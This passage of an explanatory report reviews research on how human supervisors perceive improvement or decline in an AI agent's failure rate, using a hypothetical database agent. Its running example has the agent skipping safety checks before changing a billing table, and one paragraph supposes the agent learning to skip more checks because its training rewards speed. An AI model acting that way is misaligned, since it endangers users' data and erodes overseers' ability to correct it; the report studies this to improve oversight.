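Gallistel and colleagues (2014) proposed that people keep their estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong enough, so the estimate stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. In their model, known as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", the person first tests whether recent outcomes fit the current estimate, and keeps the estimate if they fit well enough. If they don't, the person tests whether the reliability changed at some earlier moment. When the evidence for a change is strong enough, the person marks that moment as a change point and bases a new estimate only on the outcomes since then. Otherwise, the person may reconsider the last change point and delete it.

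Gallistel and colleagues saw such jumps in people's ratings, but Forsgren and colleagues argued that the response method may have produced them. The slider in that study stayed where the participant had last left it, and moving it took effort, so people may have waited until a correction seemed worth making. When Forsgren and colleagues took this into account, delta rules could explain the data best.

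The slider in the ship experiments went back to 50% each time, which removed the reward for doing nothing but may have pulled ratings towards the middle. A supervisor at work has no slider, and their opinion of an agent usually stands until they make the effort to revise it, which is closer to Gallistel's arrangement than to Hutchinson's. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people with long experience of a system may shift towards the stepwise pattern in Gallistel's model, because they are confident in their estimate and have less reason to keep checking it. Participants in their data saw at most 160 decisions, whereas people in studies that support Gallistel's model typically saw thousands.

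### Which model fits best?

Strickland and colleagues fitted every model to each participant separately and compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable quantities. The two-speed delta rule ranked first in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, "start low", it ranked second to a memory-sampling model, but it ranked first when one participant with unusual answers was excluded.

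Participants reacted strongly to the latest outcome, but their underlying opinion of the aid changed slowly. The ordinary delta rule did fairly well but could not reproduce both patterns at once, because a learning rate high enough to match the strong reactions made long-run learning too fast. The two-speed rule can reproduce both because it can switch to the fast estimate for a few ratings and then return to the slow one. The ranking of the rules stayed the same when the researchers allowed for people who habitually overstate or understate probabilities.

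Even the winning model leaves a lot unexplained. It treats each rating as the learned estimate plus random variation with a standard deviation of between 10 and 21 percentage points. Two ratings from the same person could therefore differ by ten points or more even if the person had learned nothing new in between. When a supervisor says that an agent seems "a bit better this month", some of the change may be this random variation.

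### Differences between people

For 83% of participants, a single model fit clearly best, but it was often not the model that fit best overall. The two delta rules together best described 26% to 61% of these participants, depending on the condition. The "if it ain't broke" model best described 37% of them in the start-high condition. The Bayesian model, which gives equal weight to every outcome, never best described more than 9%.

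A good many participants were best described as not updating at all. Strickland and colleagues put their share of the clearly classified participants at between 7% and 47%, although their own table also has a 4%. In the third experiment, the share depended on how far the reliability fell:

| Fall in reliability | Best described as not updating |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 30% | 4% |
| From 90% to 50% | 26% |
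| From 90% to 70% | 47% |

Some of these people may not have been trying, as Strickland and colleagues suggest. But a lack of effort alone would not explain why there were so many more of them when the drop was small, unless the groups happened to be very different. A fall from 90% to 70% triples the errors, from four to 12 over 40 decisions, yet almost half of the clearly classified participants gave ratings that showed no sign of learning from this.

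In the constant condition, where the aid's reliability never changed, only 13% fell into this group. Most of the others kept revising their ratings of the aid.

Two supervisors could therefore judge the same record differently. In the second experiment, people who fitted the "if it ain't broke" model barely reacted to the latest outcome but did learn over longer stretches. Those who fitted the two-speed rule reacted strongly to the latest outcome and more weakly to the long-run reliability. If an agent failed on Friday after a good month, a supervisor in the first group might see no change, while one in the second might suddenly consider the agent dangerous.

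### Smaller drops

The smallest change in the ship experiments was 15 percentage points. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined smaller ones. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first did at least 60 training trials to learn how reliable the aid was. They then checked each of its decisions in 100 more trials and pressed a "Failure" button if they judged that its reliability had fallen permanently. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

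Tan and colleagues calculated how far an aid's reliability would have to drop for a person to have an even chance of reporting the drop. For a report within 20 trials, the drop was 18 percentage points for an aid that started at 75% reliability and 16 for one that started at 90%. Both figures are extrapolations, because they are larger than any drop in the experiment. For a report within 100 trials, the figures were 2.5 and 4.6 points.

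It may seem from this that people are better at noticing a decline in a less reliable aid, but they were also quicker to report one that had not happened. The fitted curves give these chances that a typical participant pressed the button within 100 trials:

| Starting reliability | No loss | Loss of 5 points | Loss of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

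Much of the difficulty comes from the evidence itself. Suppose errors occur at random and someone who knows the aid used to be 90% reliable counts them. If this person reports a decline after 15 or more errors in 100 trials, they will report one 7% of the time when nothing has changed and catch 54% of five-point losses. The typical participant did about as well. For the aid that started at 75%, a count with the participants' 31% rate of false reports would catch about 73% of five-point losses, compared with the participants' 68%.

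This result is more encouraging than the ratings in the ship experiments, perhaps because the task was easier in some ways. Participants had just finished a training phase to compare against, knew which kind of change to look for, and had to make only one decision. They still varied widely in how readily they reported a decline. When reliability fell from 90% to 85%, someone one standard deviation more cautious than average about reporting a decline would have reported it only 16% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less cautious would have reported it 89% of the time. The less cautious person would also have reported a decline in 39% of the scenarios without one.

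The aid's error rate was never below 10% in this experiment or below 5% in the ship experiments. None of these studies tested a steady drift in reliability. The closest experiments are *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, in which reliability rose or fell from one block of trials to the next. Trust did not follow the changes in either experiment.

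### The same learner with a rarer failure

The following figures are an extrapolation of these ways of learning to the database agent, whose failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. Nobody has measured learning rates for errors this rare, and people may well learn differently when they wait days for a failure or weeks to hear of it.

Suppose four supervisors all correctly believe that the agent fails on 2% of its changes. The agent then fails once, and afterwards makes 50 sound changes in a row over a little more than a day.

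| Way of learning | Estimated failure rate after the failure | After 50 sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all outcomes, with 10,000 changes so far | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| Delta rule with a rate of 0.03 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Two-speed rule with rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points | 36% | 1.1% |
| No updating | 2% | 2% |

With the delta rule, a single failure moves the estimate by about three percentage points, three times the improvement the supervisor is trying to detect. After 53 sound changes in a row, the estimate drops below 1%, as though the agent had improved, but an unchanged agent will have a run that long after about a third of its failures. Under the two-speed rule, the supervisor would briefly believe after a failure that the agent fails more than a third of the time, and one sound change would bring the estimate back to about 5%. This jump depends heavily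 on the threshold. At 35 points instead of 30, the supervisor would never leave the slow estimate.

The supervisor who gives every outcome equal weight adjusts too slowly. If the agent really does improve and fails on only 1% of its next 2,300 changes, this supervisor's estimate will still be 1.8% after those changes, nearly twelve weeks later. The supervisor who never updates will be wrong for as long as the agent stays improved.

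For a person who follows the delta rule, chance causes much more error here than lag. When a failure rate falls steadily, the estimate trails it by about 32 actions at a learning rate of 0.03. If the rate takes 2,300 actions to fall from 2% to 1%, this lag makes the estimate wrong by just over 0.01 percentage points. Chance makes the estimate for the old agent vary with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The estimate is about as precise as a simple average of the last 66 actions, far fewer than the supervisor needs to compare the two agents.

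A lower learning rate would make the estimate steadier. For the estimate to be as precise as an average of 2,300 actions, the rate would have to be about 0.0009, roughly a thirty-fifth of the rate in the example. A single failure would then move the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if the agent suddenly improved, the supervisor's estimate would take four weeks to reflect half of the change and 13 weeks to reflect 90%.

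## Do people notice improvement as readily as decline?

The weight a supervisor should give one week's results depends on how noisy such results are and how often the agent actually changes. A week with little risk-taking is better evidence of improvement if developers update the agent every few days than if its policy has stayed the same for a year. Experiments suggest that people give both factors too little weight, so they overreact in some settings and underreact in others. People also seem to notice decline sooner than improvement, but some of that difference may come from caution, and some of it is reasonable.

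### Red and blue urns

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied the problem with two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue ones. A computer started with the red urn, and before each draw it could switch permanently to the blue one. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched ten draws in each of 18 rounds and, after every ball, stated the probability that the computer had switched. The screen showed the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, which was all the information participants needed to calculate the correct probability. After each round, they learned whether and when the computer had switched.

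Let q be the chance of a switch before each draw. Let d be the strength of one ball as evidence, meaning how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. If the odds that the switch has already happened are o, Bayes' rule says that a blue ball changes them to

new odds = d × (o + q) / (1 − q)

After a red ball, d becomes 1/d. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If each urn holds 60% of its own colour (d = 1.5) and q is 5%, the odds of a switch rise from 0 to 0.08 after the first ball and 0.20 after the second, which is a probability of 17%. If each urn holds 90% of its own colour (d = 9) and q is 20%, the probability after the same two balls is 96%. Li and colleagues, who use this example, give 92%, which is correct if q is 10%. Someone who answers 60% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

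Massey and Wu used three values of d and four of q, which made 12 conditions. They then fitted a version of the formula in which people could misjudge both quantities. The last column converts their estimates into the values that people seemed to be using:

| Quantity | True value | Value people acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch (q) | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |
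| Strength of one ball (d) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.6 |

Participants responded only partly to the differences between conditions. When the chance of a switch was ten times as high, they acted as though it were only three times as high. This is system neglect, which the constant reactions in the ship experiments resembled. It predicts more overreaction when signals are noisy and change is rare, and more underreaction when signals are clear and change is frequent.

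The prediction is only about how reactions differ between conditions, so people can underreact in every condition and still fit it. In 11 of the 12 conditions, the median revision after a blue ball was too small. Across all conditions, a blue ball raised the median estimate by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 15.8 under the formula.

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, because when the right answer is close to 100%, almost any mistake is an underestimate. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment in which sequences from different conditions had the same right answer, and they found system neglect there too.

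### Practice helps only a little

In the first experiment, the urns and the chance of a switch changed from round to round, which may have made them hard to learn. Li and colleagues then gave each of 240 students one combination of urns and switch probability for all 20 rounds. System neglect still correctly predicted the direction of 43 of 48 comparisons between conditions, and 40 of 48 in the last four rounds alone. This time the average reaction was too strong in the noisiest and most stable conditions. The students earned about 15% less than someone using Bayes' rule would have, and they improved mainly where the signals were clearest.

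Li and colleagues explain the slow learning with a rule of thumb that comes close to the right answers. The person adds a fixed amount to the probability after each blue ball and makes another fixed adjustment after each red one. The best amount to add is about five percentage points in the noisiest and most stable condition, and 58 in the clearest and least stable. But a single round can suggest a very different amount. In one round of a condition between these extremes, the rule that would have paid best in hindsight earned 22 cents. In other rounds of the same condition, that rule's results ranged from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents.

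A supervisor has a harder task than these students because nobody tells the supervisor at the end of the month when the agent changed. The formula still provides a benchmark for the database agent. Suppose the agent can only improve, and does so in one jump, from an average of four failures a week to two. A week with one failure is then about 3.7 times as likely if the agent has improved as if it hasn't.

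| Weeks in a row with one failure | Probability of improvement, if 2% likely each week | If 20% likely each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 48% |
| 2 | 26% | 84% |
| 3 | 59% | 96% |

A supervisor who is 60% sure after two such weeks is too confident if the agent seldom changes and too cautious if it changes often. The supervisor needs the developer's update history as well as the failure counts to know which is the case.

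### When there is no single moment of change

System neglect is a weaker guide to how supervisors judge an agent that improves gradually. Participants in the urn experiments had to judge whether a switch had happened yet, but there is no switch when an agent gets slightly better every week. Suppose the database agent's average falls steadily from four failures a week to two over 23 weeks. The average falls by less than 0.1 each week, while the weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of between 1.4 and 2. A supervisor who attends mainly to the latest count will overreact to most weeks. The overreactions to good and bad weeks may cancel out, though, so the supervisor's opinion won't necessarily have moved too far by week 23.

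Li and colleagues cite evidence of system neglect in a forecasting task with continuous change, so system neglect isn't limited to sudden switches. But the level in that task wandered up and down, which is different from improving slowly.

In the urn experiments, neither colour is better than the other. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* studied pricing decisions, where shifts could be welcome or unwelcome, and combined system neglect with people's attitudes to risk. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern there. System neglect can therefore distort judgements of both improvement and decline, and any difference between the two needs another explanation.

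### Good news is weaker evidence

Some of the difference arises because a week's failure count can give stronger evidence of decline than of improvement. Suppose an observer knows that the database agent averages either two or four failures a week and initially considers both equally likely. A week without failures favours the lower average by about 7 to 1, the most any single week can. A week with seven failures favours the higher average by about 17 to 1. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer needs about four weeks on average if failures have doubled from two to four, and about five if they have halved from four to two.

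A supervisor who recognises a decline a little sooner than an equal improvement may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly. A large gap in timing would be harder to justify this way.

### A risk that becomes worth taking

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) tested gradual change in both directions. On each of 100 turns, participants chose between a safe option that always paid 250 points and a risky one that paid either 500 or nothing. For one group, the chance of winning the 500 points started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a turn. For another it started at 100% and fell at the same pace, and for a third it stayed at 50%. The better choice therefore changed halfway through for the first two groups. Some participants saw what both options had paid on each turn ("full feedback"), while others saw only the result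 of their own choice ("partial feedback"). The researchers recruited 525 people online and excluded 47 who had barely tried one of the options.

| Feedback | Better option chosen in second half, risk improving | Better option chosen in second half, risk worsening | Safe option chosen when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 52% | 64% | 56% |
| Partial | 44% | 67% | 62% |

People adapted more slowly when the risky option was improving. Under partial feedback, this could have been because they had stopped choosing it and so never saw it improve. But with full feedback they saw every result, and most still didn't favour the risky option until about turn 75. By then, participants whose risky option was getting worse were making the better choice more than 75% of the time.

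Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that improvement is harder to detect, but a preference for safety could produce gaps of about the same size. In the second half, the safe option was the better choice for people whose risky option was getting worse, but not for those whose risky option was improving. If nobody had noticed any change and everyone had chosen as the third group did, then with full feedback 56% would have made the better choice in the worsening condition and 44% in the improving one. That gap of 12 percentage points equals the actual gap. With partial feedback, the same calculation gives a gap of 24 points, and the actual gap was 23.

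This comparison is rough because the third group's figures cover all 100 turns. People in the changing conditions also learned something, since their choices shifted over time. A questionnaire afterwards gave some evidence that people perceived improvement and decline differently. Under partial feedback, people were more likely to realise that their risky option had changed if it had worsened than if it had improved.

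A supervisor faces a similar choice between approving changes by hand and letting the agent make them alone. Someone who keeps approving everything by hand may not have noticed an improvement, or may have noticed it and still prefer to be safe. An observer can't tell which from the supervisor's choices.

In this experiment, people who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better to changes in both directions. Relying on recent outcomes is unlikely to help with the database agent. A chance that moves from 1% to 100% within 100 turns soon shows up in the latest few results, but a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% does not.

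### How much proof people ask for

People also seem to need more evidence to believe that an improvement is real than that a decline is. Jacobs's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* describes ten studies that the Chicago researchers Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein published in 2017. In the first, 239 people read eight descriptions of gradual change, such as a good athlete starting to perform badly or a bad one starting to perform well. They said how many signs of change would convince them that it would last. On every topic, they needed fewer signs of decline than of improvement.

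That comparison doesn't separate the direction of change from the starting point, because a good athlete's bad day and a poor athlete's good day may not be equally surprising. Another of the ten studies avoided this problem by showing five hundred people the same ambiguous graph, supposedly of the American economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. The researchers told half of them that it suggested gradual improvement and the other half that it suggested gradual decline. Those told it suggested decline were more inclined to see a clear trend in the same data instead of noise.

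A supervisor could have good reason to act on weaker evidence of decline than of improvement. If a false alarm means an afternoon of extra checking and a missed decline means a week of repairs, it makes sense to tighten the controls early, even if the supervisor thinks the agent has probably not changed. O'Brien and Klein found a difference in what participants believed, and no decision depended on their answers.

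People sometimes accept that something has improved but still give it little credit. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports 14 experiments in which 10,556 adults judged various wrongdoers trying to do better. If the improvement fell short of full reform, participants tended to dismiss it and lump the improved cases with the unimproved ones. They took the shortfall as a sign that the wrongdoer wasn't serious about changing.

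If the company's rule is that the agent must never skip a safety check, a supervisor may likewise see no improvement when an agent goes from skipping 20 checks a week to skipping ten, even though it has halved the number of risky actions. But people may be less inclined to look for serious intent in software, and the experiments don't directly show how they would judge a learning agent.

### Trust in an aid that gets better

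Researchers at Dalhousie University examined trust in an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell. Participants decided whether a picture contained more orange or more blue, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. The aid offered its own answer. Over six blocks of 50 decisions, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. After every ten decisions, participants marked on a scale how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

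*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* summarises the researchers' first experiment, in which trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. These participants never learned whether the aid's answers were correct. The improving aid's poor start may also have mattered, because trust did rise in a further group whose aid began at 70%.

In the next experiment, 80 participants gave their own answer before they saw the aid's, and could then change it. This let the researchers directly measure reliance as how often people who disagreed with the aid switched to its answer. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid got worse. Reliance rose by about two percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about three in the second. Neither trend was statistically clear by itself, but the difference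 between them was. Over the whole experiment, reliance changed by only 10 to 15 points, while the aid's reliability changed by 50.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, another 80 people learned the right answer after every decision, unlike participants in the earlier experiments. Their trust still stayed flat. It was higher throughout in the group that had started with a reliable aid, even after that aid had become no better than a coin toss.

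The participants' scores followed the aid's reliability, but this doesn't show that people noticed changes that their ratings didn't reflect. Someone who accepts every answer from the aid will score 50% in its worst block and 100% in its best without noticing any change. Only the measure of switching gives evidence of whether people changed their behaviour, and the effect there was small.

Ratings did follow reliability in the ship experiments, perhaps because participants rated how likely the aid was to be right next time, a more specific question than whether they could trust it. Other differences between the tasks may also have contributed. Still, a supervisor who reports trusting an agent "about as much as before" has not given an estimate of its failure rate, and may be relying on it more or less than before.

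### Trust after a failure

When a system fails briefly and then works as well as before, trust can recover completely. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated automated car. On the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points during the drive, and cameras tracked how much of the time they watched the road instead of a video.

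Trust fell by about a third after the first failure, whether the failures came early or late in the drive. Ebinger and colleagues followed the recovery in the 20 drivers whose car had failed early. Their trust dropped at once and recovered more slowly, but it recovered fully before the drive ended. They also watched the road more after the failure, but this extra attention faded about as quickly as it had appeared, while their trust was still lower than before the failure.

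This is recovery from a lapse, which is different from noticing that a system has become better than it ever was. The drivers also saw both failures as they happened. A supervisor who learns in June of something the agent did in April doesn't get to watch a comparable period without failures afterwards.

Yu, Conway and colleagues also found that failures affect trust more than successes do, and that trust changes more slowly as people become familiar with a system. The larger effect of failures doesn't necessarily mean that people notice decline sooner than improvement. Under the delta rule, each success by a good aid moves the estimate of its reliability less than an error does, but successes are much more frequent. After the same number of decisions, the estimate will on average have covered the same share of a 20-point rise in reliability as of a 20-point fall.

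### Extending a trend by eye

A supervisor who sees failures falling also has to judge how far they will keep falling. When people extend a plotted trend by eye, they usually draw it too flat. Michael Lawrence and Spyros Makridakis reported in 1989 that people's forecasts lay below the continuation of a rising line and above the continuation of a falling one. A supervisor who does the same with an agent's failures will expect less improvement than the past trend implies.

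One explanation is that people start from the last point and adjust too little for the trend. Another is that other trends in the experiment influence them. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested both in 2013. They found that people made some shallow trends steeper, which adjusting too little can't explain. The errors also appeared when people forecast only one series, with no others to influence them. Harvey and Reimers favoured a third explanation, that people have adapted to a world in which steep trends tend to level off.

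When a record is noisy, it is often sensible to predict a flatter trend than the record shows. Suppose a supervisor fits a straight line to ten weeks of results from an agent that averages three failures a week. From chance alone, the slope has a standard error of about 0.19 failures a week. If the true trends of such agents average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best forecast is a trend about half as steep as the fitted line.

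Flattening a trend can also be sensible when learning slows down. The Crow-AMSAA model fitted earlier to the database agent, with a β of 0.7, gives about 1.7 failures a week at week five and 1.4 at week ten. A straight line through these two points predicts 0.75 at week 20, but the model predicts 1.14. A supervisor who halved the line's slope after week ten would expect 1.08, which is much closer to the model's prediction.

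Statisticians sometimes flatten trends deliberately. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published a forecasting method that shrinks the trend by a fixed fraction at each step into the future, and it has performed well in forecasting competitions. Suppose an agent's weekly failure count has been falling by 0.2 each week, and the method makes each week's change 80% of the one before. The forecast count will then fall by at most another 0.8 in total, however far ahead the supervisor looks.

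Predicting that failures will level off is a mistake when the supervisor knows why they are falling and expects the cause to continue at the same pace. Suppose the developers add an automatic safety check to one more database table each week, and each table accounts for the same number of failures. The count should then fall in a straight line until every table has a check. If the supervisor expects it to level off halfway, the company may keep paying people to approve changes long after the checks have made this unnecessary.

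## What happens when failures are rare, outcomes late and luck decides?

A supervisor of a fairly safe agent can go for weeks without seeing it fail. In the ship experiments, the aid got at least one decision in 20 wrong, and participants learned of every error immediately. A deployed agent may fail only once in several hundred actions, the damage may take months to surface, and a shortcut that causes harm once may cause none the next time. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions one at a time, using gambles, picture searches and games rather than agents that learn.

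### Rare losses learned from experience

When people learn the odds from their own experience, they often choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of three points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Half the students read these odds. The others could press a button for each option as often as they liked to see sample results, before making one choice for real money.

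Thirty-six percent of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. A supervisor often faces a similar choice between approving every change by hand, which always takes a little time, and leaving the agent alone, which risks an occasional large loss.

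Much of the effect came from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times, or about seven times per option, and an event with a 10% chance of occurring on each draw has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its true odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 (46%) who saw it at least as often as expected. That is not far from the 36% of students who took the gamble after reading the odds, although 13 people are too few for a firm comparison.

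Small samples can mislead most of the people who see them, even when the samples are right on average. Suppose 1,000 supervisors each watched a different agent for a week of 200 actions, and every agent had a true failure rate of 0.2%. About 670 supervisors would see no failures, and the other 330 would see a failure rate of 0.5% or more. The average across all 1,000 would still be correct.

The students also gave more weight to recent results. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's samples into an earlier and a later half and predicted the choice from each. The later half predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 59% for the earlier half. Rare events are seldom among the latest few results, so a person who relies on those will usually give rare events too little weight, even after long experience.

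Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error alone could explain why people seem to underweight rare events when they learn from experience, without anything unusual in how they weigh what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that something beyond sampling error is involved. If small samples are the whole problem, giving a supervisor a full year's record should solve it, but if people also lean on recent results, a supervisor with the full record may still judge mainly by the last few weeks.

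People who read about a risk and people who live with it may therefore disagree even when both have the facts right. Hertwig and colleagues describe a parent who reads that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccination, and a doctor who has vaccinated many children and seen none. Similarly, a manager who has read a report about agents deleting data may worry more than a supervisor who works with an agent every day.

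### Alarm after a failure, calm the rest of the time

These results seem to contradict the ship experiments, in which people's ratings dropped sharply after an error. But a recency effect can produce both. At the learning rate of 0.03 used earlier, the delta rule gives the following pattern:

| True failure rate | Estimate just after a failure | Sound changes until the estimate is too low again | Share of the time the estimate is too low |
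|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 30 | 58% |
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 91 | 83% |

The estimates just after a failure are for a supervisor who had the right figure beforehand. Over a long period, the average estimate is correct at both failure rates. But with the safer agent, the supervisor briefly overestimates the danger sixteenfold and then underestimates it until the next failure, which comes two and a half weeks later on average.

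A supervisor who follows this rule will therefore tend to report an improvement when asked during a quiet week and a decline when asked the day after a failure, even if the agent hasn't changed. This again extrapolates from experiments with far more frequent errors.

### Failures that reviewers overlook

So far we have assumed that the supervisor notices every failure. In practice, someone has to find failures in a log or a set of results, and people searching for something rare often miss it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

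People who missed a tool may have seen it but pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 people each search 1,400 displays for tools, and half of the people could press a key to take back their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
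| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People with the extra key missed 27% of the rarest tools before making corrections, about the same share as people without it. They used the key almost entirely to report tools they had first said they didn't see. People without the key also answered faster than usual just before a miss and slowed down just after one, as if they had noticed the mistake.

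Corrections may not help with every kind of search, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the problem stubborn and reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which rarity did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy, so the evidence on experts is mixed. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in their study of 60 people to wandering thoughts.

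People miss targets even more often when the targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for forbidden items in luggage, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

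If reviewers of an agent's log behave in the same way, an improving agent will appear to improve faster than it does. Suppose they miss skipped checks as often as Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed tools when they could not correct their responses. If the agent goes from skipping 10% of its checks to skipping 2%, the recorded rate falls from 8.1% to about 1.4%, which is almost sixfold instead of fivefold. That distortion is small, but if a type of failure falls from 1% of actions to 0.15%, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 92% to 27%, a decline of less than sevenfold will look like a decline of about 23-fold.

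Reviewing an agent's log differs from screening luggage because a reviewer can reread an entry and run a program to search for known problems. The luggage figures also compare different items rather than one item that became rarer. The calculation therefore shows only what could happen, and the size of the effect for agents is unknown.

Deliberately making failures more frequent only partly solves the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

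### The same skipped check, with and without a failure

The database agent changes the billing table without first trying the change on a copy. As in the running example, a fifth of such changes fail. If this one works, perhaps nobody will mention it. If it scrambles 300 invoices, the supervisor will want to know why the agent skipped the check. The agent made the same choice with the same information in both cases, but the supervisor will probably judge it differently.

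Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated it in five studies with undergraduates, who judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. The gamble was worth $240 on average, so the choice was reasonable. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

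The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result gave them no reason to think he had overlooked something. The result still affected how they rated the decision makers' thinking and competence, and how willing they were to let those people decide for them. A supervisor makes a judgement close to this last one when deciding how much freedom to give an agent.

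The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 participants and a plan registered in advance, and again found outcome bias. Their version did not rely on comparing one person's answers to different outcomes.

*Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. One such situation is when the observer knows less than the decision maker did. A supervisor who can't tell whether the agent had good reason to think a change was safe can learn something from what happened.

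A supervisor can learn only a little from one result, however. Suppose the supervisor thinks it equally likely that a tenth or a fifth of the agent's unchecked changes fail. If Tuesday's change works, the probability of the lower figure rises from 50% to 53%. If it fails, that probability drops to 33%. Either result is evidence about f, the share of risky actions that fail, but not about r, the share of actions that are risky, because the agent skipped the check in both cases. A supervisor who concludes from the scrambled invoices that the agent has become more reckless has confused f with r.

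An unchecked change that works is a near miss, a risky action that could have failed but by luck did not. The agent that skips 20 checks a week and has four failures also has 16 near misses. A supervisor who counts those near misses as successes will think the agent's shortcuts mostly go well.

Dillon and Tinsley described in 2008 how people take near misses as proof of safety. How much a supervisor can learn from a lucky result depends on what they already know. If one in five unchecked changes fails, an agent that makes five of them will succeed every time in about a third of cases. A supervisor who already knows that failure rate learns nothing new from five successes about the danger of the sixth change.

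For a supervisor who considers failure rates of 10% and 20% equally likely, the five good results raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 64%. But even if the lower rate is correct, the next unchecked change still has a 10% chance of failing.

The wording of a log can also hide near misses. If an entry reads only "change completed", a supervisor can't tell from it whether the change was safe or was unchecked and happened to work.

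A learning agent can draw the same wrong lesson as its supervisor. Sixteen of its 20 skipped checks save time with no apparent harm, and the other four lead to failures. If its training rewards speed and penalizes those failures too lightly, the agent may learn to skip more checks while its supervisor, who sees the same run of good results, becomes more relaxed about skipped checks.

### Blaming the wrong decision

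When a result arrives late, the supervisor also has to work out which earlier action caused it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people deal with it in a naval battle game with two AI advisors. They recruited 30 video game players and analysed data from 26.

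Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one advisor suggested how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other suggested how many to send against the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes, so a player who launched all five early had none left for later. The final score depended on the damage to the two carriers and appeared when the game ended. Everyone played six games of varying difficulty.

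Players reacted more to bad results than to good ones. They mostly kept their approach after a success, but those who had played aggressively often changed it after a failure. Players became more cautious after a score of −4 or worse than after a score of 4 or better, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. When Parakh and Feigh included milder wins and losses, they found no reliable difference.

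Scores depended mostly on when players sent out their defenders, and players did best when they sent them late and a few at a time. Yet after a bad game, many players left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack, whose timing affected scores less. Parakh and Feigh suggest that these players felt short of defenders and so kept aircraft in reserve.

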